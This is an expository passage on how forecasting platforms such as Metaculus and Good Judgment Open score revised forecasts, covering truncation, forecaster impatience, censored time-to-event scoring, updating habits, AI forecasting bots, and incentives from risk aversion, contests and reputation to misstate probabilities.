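The size of the fault depends on the weights. The table reuses the two-week example, with a 364-day question and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10%.

| Weights | Best report, dividing by the weights up to resolution | Best report, dividing by the weights up to the planned close |
|---|---|---|
| Linear falling | 60% | 10% |
| Equal | 74% | 10% |
| Square-root rising | 93% | 10% |
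| Linear rising | 99% | 10% |

Linear rising weights, which Schuler and colleagues recommend as the default, do worst. If the event happens after two weeks, those two weeks get all of the weight, but if it hasn't happened by the deadline, they get less than 0.2%. Dividing by the total weight planned for the full period restores the incentive to forecast honestly, but then early surprises hardly count, and a forecaster who dismissed an event two weeks before it happened would lose almost no points. This is a further reason to prefer equal or falling weights if people want early warning of dangerous AI abilities.

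### Why impatience also inflates early risk

Truncation controls how much each day counts, but not when forecasters get their reward. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a Yes would earn him many points, but that a No would probably take five years to resolve, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

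This is the kind of impatience that, as Hoga and Lehmann proved, can undo a proper rule. They illustrate it with a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first match. She can win the series in the second match or the third, but Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster has to say how likely Alice is to win, and receives her reward as soon as the series is decided. An impatient forecaster gives extra weight to a quick win for Alice, so her best report is

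(b + e × r) ÷ (1 + e × r)

Here b is her real probability that Alice wins, e is the probability that Alice wins early, and r is the extra value of an early reward, so r = 0.1 means an early reward is worth 10% more to her than a late one. With b at 30% and e at 20%, her best report is 31% if r is 0.1, and 42% if r is 1, when an early reward is worth twice as much. If she is perfectly patient, or if Alice can't win early, her best report is b. Otherwise, if the question is whether Bob will win, she should understate his chances.

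Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of when something will happen. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for "Will it have happened by this date?" over all possible dates. An impatient forecaster does best by multiplying her probability for each date by the present value to her of a reward on that date, then rescaling so the total is 1. Suppose she thinks an event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and discounts future rewards at 10% a year. Her best report then has a median of 3.8 years instead of 5.

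Hoga and Lehmann sorted Metaculus questions by hand to see whether forecasters behave like this. They found 775 with a fixed resolution date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve early, but only as Yes, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Metaculus truncates its scores but awards points soon after a question resolves, so an impatient forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate on the second group.

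The main analysis covers 202 forecasters who each forecast at least 40 questions of both kinds. It compares each forecaster's calibration on the two kinds, so the result can't be explained by different people choosing different questions. It also reweights the questions to balance their topics, because elections made up 25% of the forecasts on fixed-date questions and 3% of those on the other kind. Neither adjustment changed the result much. The table gives the forecasts that correspond to different actual frequencies in the fitted model.

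| How often the events happened | Forecast, fixed-date questions | Forecast, questions that could resolve Yes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

Forecasts on fixed-date questions were close to the truth, except for unlikely events. When the event could happen early, forecasts were too high, and the gap grew with the event's probability. For example, events that happened 70% of the time received forecasts of about 79%. The exact figure in the last row is 100.4%, which is impossible and shows the limits of fitting a straight line. For rare events, forecasts hardly differed between the two kinds of question, so these data give little reason to think that impatience greatly inflates forecasts of unlikely catastrophes.

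### Is it impatience or a mistake?

Forecasts in the data were too high on questions that could resolve Yes early, but that doesn't show impatience was the cause. People might overestimate how likely things are to happen before a deadline, which would produce much the same pattern.

Hoga and Lehmann reply by testing 197 questions of the opposite kind, which could resolve No early but Yes only at the end, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatient forecasters would understate these probabilities, while those biased towards Yes would still overstate them. The forecasts were too low on average, though the pattern was less clear than in the main data. Most of these questions were about sports and other competitions, and there were too few for the full analysis.

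This is good evidence against a simple bias towards Yes, but weaker evidence against a tendency to expect decisive events too soon. Someone with that tendency would overestimate the chance that a war starts this year and the chance that Germany goes out in the first round. The bias would favour Yes on some questions and No on others, just as impatience does.

The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that impatience explains the whole gap. Impatience can multiply a forecaster's odds by at most the ratio of a reward's value now to its value at the deadline. The odds implied by 79% are about 1.6 times those implied by 70%, so forecasters would have to value points now at least 1.6 times as much as points at the deadline. That would be a lot of impatience, since most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, with a median of 118 days.

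The measured exaggeration is larger than mild impatience would produce. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their data understate the problem, because people like to be honest and some don't know how the scoring works, but those are reasons to expect a small effect. The theory also predicts more exaggeration when the wait is longer. Yet using each person's first forecast on a question, when the wait was longest, instead of the last made the gap only slightly larger, an increase well within the margin of error. Impatience probably plays some part, but something else may be contributing too. For example, some forecasters may not have known about truncation and may have thought that early exaggeration would improve their scores.

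Hoga and Lehmann call for a controlled experiment. A simple version would give two groups the same questions and pay one group at resolution and the other at the deadline. If both groups gave equally high forecasts, impatience could not be the reason the forecasts were high.

### Four remedies, each with a cost

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways to deal with forecasters' impatience. One is to increase later rewards to make up for the wait, but the grader would have to know how much each forecaster discounts the future, and the payments would become hard to explain.

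She could instead withhold all rewards until a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most fields because it is simple. But if the date is too far away, forecasters may stop caring about the reward, and if it is too near, the question misses the long-term risks. Asking about several dates helps, although a handful of probabilities contains less information than a full forecast of the timing. Also, no one can withhold praise until the date arrives. If someone publicly predicts that AI will do X soon and it does, their reputation improves that day, while someone who correctly predicts that it won't may wait years for credit.

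A third option is to offer no reward. This removes the formal incentive to exaggerate, but also the incentive to be careful, and reputational incentives remain. Metaculus forecasters were mostly competing for points and reputation, not money, and their forecasts were still too high.

Finally, the grader could correct the forecasts afterwards, but she would need to know how much each forecaster exaggerates. The Metaculus averages may not apply to other people or to longer questions, and forecasters who expect a correction could exaggerate more to offset it.

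The choice depends partly on the cause. Paying forecasters at the deadline should help if they are impatient, but not if they are making an honest mistake. In that case, feedback on their calibration might help.

### Grading a date before it arrives

If someone grades a batch of "before 2030" questions in 2027, nearly all the resolved ones will have resolved Yes, because a question usually can't resolve No until its deadline. Grading only the resolved questions makes people who gave high probabilities look better than they are. For this reason, Hoga and Lehmann excluded questions whose deadlines had not passed.

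The same problem affects forecasts of dates, such as the year AI will reach some milestone. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) examines how to grade these forecasts at a cutoff fixed in advance, when the grader knows either when the event happened or only that it hasn't happened yet.

Taggart and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 products that fail after different lengths of time. One forecaster has the best information and uses it correctly. Another has the same information but expects products to fail too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the second forecaster did better, with 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). If only events that have already happened count, forecasters score better by treating every event as certain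 to happen before the cutoff.

Their solution is to include every case but score each forecast only up to the cutoff:

score = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

In this formula, τ is the cutoff and F(s) is the stated probability that the event happens by time s. H(s) is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. The formula adds up the Brier scores for all the deadlines between the start and the cutoff. Drawing on earlier work, Taggart and colleagues prove that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real probabilities for every time before the cutoff. Forecasts for later times don't affect the score. With a cutoff at six months, the better forecaster in the simulation beat the pessimist by 0.232 to 0.275.

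An early ranking can still change. Another forecaster in the simulation had good information but overestimated how long products would last. He beat a less informed but unbiased rival at the six-month cutoff and lost to him at twelve months. Both scores were valid for the periods they covered. An early grade for a forecast of AI progress likewise measures how good the forecast has been so far, and the part about the 2030s could be much better or worse.

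Many forecasters publish a single date instead of a full set of probabilities. Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader can still score that date if it is a median, meaning the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The grader replaces any date after the cutoff with the cutoff, for both the forecast and the outcome, and then measures the gap between them. Suppose the cutoff is the start of 2031 and the event hasn't happened. So far, a median at the start of 2028 has a penalty of three years, while medians of 2035 and 2060 both have a penalty of zero.

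This works because a median before the cutoff depends only on probabilities before the cutoff. The same is true of other quantiles, such as the date by which the event is 90% likely to have happened, although those need different penalties for being too early and too late. It also works for ranges between two quantiles.

Two forecasters can agree about everything up to the deadline and still have different means, or average expected dates. Suppose both give an 80% chance of some AI milestone in the next ten years, spread evenly over the period. If it takes longer, one expects it in year 15 and the other in year 20. Both have a median of 6.25 years, but their means are 7 and 8 years, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.

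Suppose a grader wants to score the means after ten years. The two forecasters agree about everything she could observe by then, so under any scoring formula they expect the same score from any given report, and the same report is best for both of them. But their honest means are different, so at least one of them has no incentive to be honest. Taggart and colleagues use this argument to prove that no formula can give every forecaster a strict incentive to report an honest mean. If the event might never happen, the mean also isn't finite, while the median can be reported as "after the cutoff".

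A grader can apply the same method to a series of revised dates by scoring each year's forecast up to one common cutoff, giving each year a weight fixed in advance, and entering zero for any year that begins after the event. She could then score Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates before the milestones arrive.

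## How do forecasting platforms score revisions, and how do forecasters respond?

Public forecasting platforms have to compare people who start on different days, update at different rates and can often see one another's forecasts. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and prediction markets each do this differently, and under each system some habits raise a forecaster's score without making them better at forecasting.

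### Five days on Metaculus

Metaculus builds its scores from the log score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, her baseline score at that moment is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Metaculus gives a forecast of 50% a score of 0. It averages scores over every instant from a question's opening to its planned close, and illustrates this with a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes.

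| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | None | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

The average is +27. The forecaster earned 49 points on day 4 without doing anything, because her day 3 forecast still stood. If she had not revised her forecast after day 2, she would have ended with −26.

Forecasting on day 2 was a good bet, even though skipping it would have raised her average to +33. A forecaster who believes 40% and reports it expects to score about +3 for the day, compared with 0 for not forecasting. Under the baseline score, a forecaster who trusts her own probabilities never expects to lose points by starting early.

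The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score (using natural logarithms) and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three people forecast 70%, 60% and 50% and the answer is Yes, their peer scores are +25, +1 and −26, which add up to zero. A day without a forecast again counts as 0, but here 0 means "as good as the average of the others", so forecasters who are absent while the others improve are scored as if they had improved too, as they are under the mean daily Brier score.

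Metaculus's general leaderboards rank forecasters by the average of their peer scores, which suits people who research a few questions deeply, and by the sum of their baseline scores, which suits people who answer many questions.

### Hidden periods, spot scores and squared prizes

Copying the community forecast is the easiest way to get a respectable score. The Metaculus community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, is more accurate than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. In 2022, Metaculus described a simple bot that copies this median as soon as it becomes visible. In its example, three people's forecasts on the third day are 55%, 90% and 30%, and the bot enters 55%. The bot can't come last that day, because it beats the person at 30% if the answer is Yes and the person at 90% if the answer is No, even though it has added no information.

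Many tournament questions begin with a hidden period, when nobody can see the community prediction. Metaculus measures coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. It can give the hidden period extra weight in this measure. If the hidden period counts for half, someone who waits to see the community prediction before forecasting can't get more than 50% coverage, however short the hidden period was.

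A spot score counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when the community prediction appears. This prevents forecasters from copying that prediction, but it also gives them no credit for later revisions, even if they respond well to news the next day.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. The previous formula multiplied the exponential of the total score by coverage. One Metaculus leaderboard for AI forecasting lists $7,685 for 2,055 points and $5,499 for 1,738, so 18% more points brought 40% more money. Squaring the sum gives forecasters a strong reason to forecast early and on every question.

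Squaring also makes the prize a nonlinear function of a proper score, which generally breaks properness. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and a rough calculation supports this for the leaders. Suppose the true probability is 80% and everyone forecasts that except one entrant, who says 90%. She gains 12 points if the answer is Yes and loses 69 if it is No, for an average loss of about 4. But squaring makes a gain worth more than an equal loss, so if her total from other questions is near zero, exaggerating still raises her expected prize. Once she expects more than about 120 points from those questions, she does better by forecasting honestly, and a leader with 2,000 points is far above that threshold.

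### Good Judgment Open and its relatives

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. For each question it calculates

relative Brier score = (forecaster's average − average of the daily median score) × participation rate

Both averages cover only the days when she had a forecast standing, and the participation rate is the share of possible days when she did. Lower scores are better. On the 0 to 1 scale, the forecaster in the five-day example averages 0.145 over her four active days. If the median score was 0.20 each day, she gets (0.145 − 0.20) × 0.8 = −0.044. An absent day again counts as matching the crowd, as does a skipped question.

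The rules have changed little since Sempere and Lawsen criticised them in 2021. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, renames the main score, but when a question resolves early, the site still averages only over the days before it resolved, so forecasters still appear to have an incentive to overstate early risk.

Good Judgment Open closes questions as of the day an event happened, even if the news comes out later, so nobody gains by raising a forecast to 99% after reading about it.

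CSET-Foretell, the other site Sempere and Lawsen examined, passed to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND, and ran on software from Cultivate Labs. RAND has since closed it and left a read-only archive of 298 scored questions, with forecasters still ranked by relative Brier score. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, the site counted only the last forecast of each day and let people quit a question, after which they received no further scores on it. Good Judgment Open forbids withdrawal so that people can't quit when a forecast starts to look bad, but as a result, someone who loses interest leaves an old forecast in place for months. Metaculus has since introduced a way to withdraw.

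These abandoned forecasts are an easy source of points under any relative score. Suppose news makes an event 95% likely while most of the crowd is still at 40%. If the event happens, a newcomer who enters 95% has a daily Brier score of 0.0025, against 0.36 for those still at 40%. She can gain this advantage without special insight, just by noticing that others have stopped paying attention, and she can look for more questions like it.

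Relative scores can also give forecasters a reason to act against the platform's interests. In an extreme case described by Sempere and Lawsen, a forecaster opens many puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, so that she looks better by comparison. A milder problem is that a forecaster who finds important evidence has a reason to keep it to herself.

*Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that such scores neglect timing. Under the relative Brier score, beating the crowd by 0.1 on the first day earns as much as beating it by 0.1 on the last day. The paper defines a good forecast as an accurate one made earlier than other good forecasts.

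### What a trader's profit measures

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys contracts, which raises the price, and her profit is the score for that revision. This resembles Hanson's market scoring rule, except that she chooses how much to stake and can sell her contracts before the question resolves.

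If a trader on a prediction market buys 100 contracts at 40 cents and sells them at 70 cents a month later, she makes $30 whether or not the event eventually happens. Her revision was good in the sense that the market price later moved in the same direction. But nobody can tell whether that price was accurate until the question resolves.

A trader with no open position also loses nothing by neglecting a question, because she has no standing forecast. But while she holds a contract, she can't use the money she spent on it, and *Forecasting rules and their flaws* notes that scoring by profit therefore discourages forecasts on long-term questions. A contract that costs 90 cents and is certain to pay $1 in three years returns only 3.6% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody gains by buying the contract to correct its price, so a market probability of 90% on a distant question may partly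 reflect interest rates.

The table summarises how someone could do well under each rule with little insight into the questions.

| Rule | Meaning of a day without a forecast | Easy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of baseline scores | As good as 50% | Many questions with nearly certain answers |
| Time-averaged peer score | As good as the average of the others | Questions where others have left old forecasts; copying the visible median |
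| Spot peer score | Irrelevant, except at the chosen moment | Checking the news just before that moment |
| Relative Brier score | As good as the median score | Old forecasts, as above; overstating events that could happen early |
| Market profit | No gain or loss | Trading on news seconds before others do |

### Is frequent updating a skill?

When a platform carries forecasts forward, its scores reflect diligence as well as judgement. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within a year. Ann says 10%, which is right, and never returns. Ben starts too high, at 15%, but lowers his number in proportion to the time left. If nothing happens, Ann's time-averaged Brier score is 0.010 and Ben's is 0.0075. Ben gets the better score even though Ann understood the question better and his updates only reflected the passing of time.

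An employer who uses the scores to decide whom to hire should compare Ann and Ben on forecasts they made on the same day, because it is easier to pay Ann to update every morning than to pay Ben to have better judgement.

A good reply on Ben's behalf is that most readers look up a forecast when they need it, not on the day someone makes it. A time-averaged score measures how accurate the standing forecast is on a randomly chosen day. Ann's forecast is better for the first four months and Ben's is better for the remaining eight, so a reader who arrives on a random day should prefer Ben's. An expert's opinion that is several months old can be less useful to that reader than a mediocre forecast made the same day.

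Both arguments are right, because a time average suits someone choosing a source to consult, while a comparison at equal lead times suits someone choosing a person to question today. A platform could also remove the mechanical part of Ben's advantage by letting forecasters enter a curve that declines over time.

The two measures can differ a lot even across a whole platform. In a discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Grilo (2023) and a reader compared Brier scores for the site's community predictions up to March 2023. The score was 0.092 at resolution, which Metaculus's track-record page showed by default, and 0.126 over the whole time the questions were open. Someone consulting the site on a random day should have expected the second, worse score.

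### Small steps, taken often

The best evidence on updating and accuracy is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), a study of 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone and had each changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data cover 481 questions with a median length of 81 days. On average, people made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed their probability by 20 percentage points when they revised it.

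The researchers repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves, then measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other. The table divides forecasters at the median for how often they updated and for how much they changed their forecasts. Brier scores are on the 0 to 1 scale, and higher discrimination is better.

| Updating habit | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
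|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.087 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.197 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.112 |
| Small, frequent changes | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.147 |

About 85% of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from discrimination, so the forecasters who made small, frequent changes scored better mainly because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

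The frequency and size of updates were associated with different strengths. How often people updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. Frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. People who made small changes were more accurate from the start and scored higher on tests of reasoning, but didn't appear to work any harder. They seem to have made small changes because their first forecasts needed little correction.

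Forecasting gets easier closer to resolution, so frequent updaters may have more accurate final forecasts only because they made them later, as Ben did. Atanasov and colleagues partly address this by analyzing individual forecasts with adjustments for their order and timing. Both habits were still associated with accuracy, so timing alone is unlikely to explain the link. But frequent updaters also cared more about the task, and adjusting for timing doesn't remove that difference.

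Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably make them less accurate. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, scores got as much as 4% worse. Enlarging the revisions by 20–30% improved scores by only 0.3%. By comparison, people who habitually made small revisions had final Brier scores about a quarter lower (better) than those of people who made large ones. Revision size is therefore useful for picking forecasters, but it would stop being useful if they knew about it and made smaller revisions to look skilled.

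More updating may also have diminishing returns. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their numbers by 11 points at a time. Among them, smaller changes still went with better scores, but the link between frequent updating and better scores was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

Forecasters who re-entered the same number more often were slightly less accurate. Someone who did this for 37% of her forecasts, rather than the average 19%, had a predicted Brier score of 0.185 rather than 0.18. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button for this purpose. The finding describes the kind of person who confirmed forecasts in the tournament, not the effect of confirming one, so it is no argument against the button. Readers can also tell from a dated confirmation that the forecaster hasn't forgotten the forecast.

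### Why more movement can go with worse scores

In apparent contrast, Grilo found that across 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions, the community prediction had worse Brier scores on questions where it moved more (correlation 0.26). Grilo measured movement by adding up the squared changes in the prediction, using only the second half of each question's life to limit the influence of unreliable early forecasts. One reader wondered whether this meant updating on Metaculus was useless or even harmful.

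Questions with more forecast movement can have worse scores even when updating helps, because the comparison is between questions and not between people. Suppose the crowd says 5% and then 1% on an easy question that resolves No. On a hard question, it says 20%, moves to 80% after surprising news halfway through, and the answer is Yes. The hard question has far more movement and a far worse average score, 0.34 against 0.001. But if the crowd had ignored the news and stayed at 20%, it would have scored 0.64, so updating nearly halved the penalty.

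Several people replying to Grilo gave this explanation, which is the most plausible one. Atanasov and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each person with others on the same question. The community prediction can also move without anyone changing their mind, because new people join and old forecasts lose weight. Grilo's result is therefore a reason to trust a prediction less when the question has been volatile, but it is weak evidence about whether a forecaster should update.

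### Forecasters that never sleep

AI systems could in principle update every forecast every hour, which would give them a large advantage on platforms where a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. The main contests between people and machines mostly exclude this advantage. Metaculus (2026), announcing its summer tournament for AI forecasting bots, says its normal tournaments of this kind "do not require updating". A smaller tournament, Market Pulse, has $7,500 in prizes and requires bots to update continuously.

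In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked 173 bots by the sum of their spot peer scores on 297 questions. It used a sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. Two bots whose averages would have put them in the top five finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. Metaculus also hid the forecasts of its ten professional forecasters to stop the bots from copying them.

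On the 99 questions that both groups answered, the professionals' combined forecast beat the ten best bots' combined forecast by 1.25 points per question, too little to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer, but that four of the ten professionals each still outscored every bot.

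Bots also compete, without prizes, in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people. Rank there depends heavily on how consistently an entrant takes part. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and others, reports that one of the site's bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup. Only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them. It outranked more than a thousand others largely because it forecast on more of the questions.

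More specialised systems have since done much better. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies involved, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). One founder told Alexander (2026), for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

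These results show that machines forecast well, but not how much of their success comes from revising. A spot score excludes later revisions, while a trading profit mixes judgement with speed. Comparing the Cup with the bot tournaments doesn't answer the question either, because the human opponents are different. A platform could find out by scoring the same people and bots on the same questions twice, once at a single moment and once over the whole period. If the bots did better relative to the people on the second score, the difference would show how much their updating helped.

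Constant updating also costs money. In the survey of bot makers that the Metaculus review cites, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question. Repeating that work daily on 300 questions for 90 days would cost about $38,000, most of the $50,000 prize pool in the main tournament. A sensible bot maker would have the bot check cheaply for relevant news and redo the full forecast only when it found some, roughly as a busy human forecaster does.

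## When does it pay to hedge early or revise too slowly?

In everyday speech, hedging means avoiding commitment. Forecasting researchers often use a narrower definition from the meteorologists Murphy and Epstein (1967), which Wilson and Ebert quote in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*: "Hedging is said to occur whenever a forecaster's judgment and forecast differ". By this definition, a forecaster who believes 50% is hedging if she says 20%, but not if she says 50%, even if that answer helps nobody.

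Under this definition, demanding a definite answer can cause hedging. Wilson and Ebert point out that a forecaster who has to say yes or no about tomorrow's weather almost always misstates her belief, because she is almost never certain. A developer that has to call a model "safe" or "unsafe" has the same problem.

When forecasts come in a series, a forecaster can misstate her belief at the start, or she can change her mind and let the published number lag behind.

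### What a proper score can't prevent

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) judge hedging by whether it improves a forecaster's long-run average score. Under a proper score with fixed weights, it never does. Under the Brier score, hedging worsens her score, on average, by the squared gap between her report and her belief. Suppose news moves her belief from 20% to 80%. Leaving her forecast at 20% worsens her score by an average of 0.36 a day, and moving it only to 50% worsens it by 0.09 a day.

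Because the gap is squared, a forecaster expects to lose very little from a small misstatement. If she reports a probability five percentage points below what she believes, her expected loss is 0.0025. If she gained just 0.001 in some other way for each point she took off her forecast, she would do best to take off five points. A proper score therefore prevents hedging only if nothing else the forecaster cares about depends on her number.

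### Risk aversion pulls forecasts towards the middle

Even a forecaster who cares only about her payment may hedge if she would accept a lower average payment in exchange for less risk. A forecast nearer 50% reduces the difference between what she gets if the event happens and what she gets if it doesn't.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give an exact formula for a forecaster with constant risk aversion who is paid by the log score:

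odds to report = (honest odds)^(1 ÷ (1 + c))

Here c is her risk aversion multiplied by the size of the stakes. If c is 1, she reports the square root of her honest odds. She would report a 90% belief (odds of 9 to 1) as 75% (3 to 1), and a 0.1% chance of disaster as 3%.

Her revisions shrink too. When her belief rises from 10% to 90%, her report rises only from 25% to 75%. She has already moved her report as far as she wants to, so waiting longer won't bring it closer to her belief, though a reader might conclude that she takes in news slowly.

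Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that risk aversion has this effect under all the usual proper scores, and tested it on 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The participants in effect stated probabilities for 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, so the right answers were known. Their reports were too close to one half, and the bias was significantly larger when the payments were ten times higher, with a top payment slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary. When the payments were imaginary, the reports were less biased but noisier. The bias also grew when the probabilities were harder to work out, so risk aversion doesn't explain all of it.

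Some participants also received a bonus if the event happened, and they reported lower probabilities. They were using the forecast as insurance, because a low forecast pays well if the event doesn't happen and they miss the bonus. An AI developer is in the opposite position, since a disaster would hurt it. If it were risk-averse and paid by a proper score, it should overstate the risk, although no realistic score would pay enough to make this worthwhile.

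Side bets can make a forecast useless. Armantier and Treich show that if a risk-averse forecaster can also bet on the event at even money, she reports 50% across a range of beliefs and adjusts her bet instead. Forecasters of AI progress who also invest in AI companies have a similar opportunity.

### Prizes push forecasts outwards

Forecasting contests usually reward rank. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

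Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) proves that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can then look overconfident. A reader can correct for this if she knows how much they exaggerate, but that requires knowing what each forecaster is competing for.

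Real contestants behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, who modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five and win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions about uncertain quantities. One contestant knew the true distribution for each question and faced 30 less accurate rivals. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer, and 17.3% when she distorted two. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best. The incentive to distort a single answer was much weaker after about ten questions.

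A second simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, gave a more worrying result. Some skilled forecasters took the question whose probability they thought was closest to 50% and changed their answer at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than any other group. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it least often, even less often than a group of unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky.

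In a long contest, a forecaster's rank should also affect her revisions. Near the end, someone just outside the prizes needs to gamble, while the leader can protect her lead by moving towards her rivals' forecasts. Both could revise without having learned anything about the event.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

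1/n + (her score − average score of the others) ÷ n

The score is proper and ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. The lottery also removes the effect of risk aversion, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better.

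But a single lottery barely favours the better forecaster. A second version holds one for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best strategy in this version only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about AI progress break this condition, since one surprising model can change the answers to many of them.

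Sempere and Lawsen add that such remedies can fail when forecasters want to build a reputation. A forecaster can enter many contests, gamble in all of them and publicise only the ones she wins. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, which would prevent this boasting but also remove much of the appeal of taking part.

### Reputation favours small steps

Many public forecasters depend on what readers think of their ability and earn nothing from a score. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) presents a single model that covers this motive, contests and bias.

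Concern for reputation can give a forecaster a reason to misstate her belief, even though accurate forecasters look good. Suppose the consensus date for some AI milestone is 2032. A forecaster's own research points to 2028, and she gives the two dates equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2030. If she publishes that, readers who trust her can infer that her research pointed to 2028. But her best guess is 2030, so she expects to look more capable if readers think her research pointed to 2030. She can lead them to think so by publishing 2031.

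Readers who expect this will stop taking her dates at face value, and the trick will stop working. In theory, forecasts then become vague instead of biased, because readers can believe "early" or "late" but not an exact year. Verbal risk ratings such as "very low" are consistent with this theory, although companies may have other reasons to prefer words to numbers.

In the laboratory experiments in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. The standard theory predicts both effects, but they also saw behaviour it doesn't predict. If the effect of uncertainty carries over to AI risk assessments, assessors are most tempted to misreport when nearly everyone already agrees, for example that a catastrophe this year is very unlikely.

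Revising a forecast can also affect how readers judge the forecaster. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* models an expert who gives a yes-or-no opinion, receives more evidence and then gives a final opinion. Readers later learn the truth and judge her ability from both opinions.

Suppose one expert in five is highly able. The first evidence is right 70% of the time for able experts and 60% for the rest. The later evidence is right 90% of the time for able experts and 65% for the rest. If readers expect everyone's final opinion to follow the later evidence, they reach these conclusions:

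| First opinion | Final opinion | Chance that the expert is able |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 29% |
| Wrong | Right | 21% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5% |

An ordinary expert whose evidence conflicts thinks there is a 55% chance that the later evidence is right. If she changes her opinion, readers will on average give her a 14.8% chance of being an able expert. If she repeats it, they will give her 15.7%. She therefore does better to repeat an opinion she thinks is probably wrong, because readers are most impressed by two right answers and changing her mind rules that out. An able expert trusts the later evidence much more and does better by changing her opinion. In the full model, readers learn that weaker experts tend to repeat themselves, so readers give less credit for repetition, and these experts repeat themselves only some of the time.

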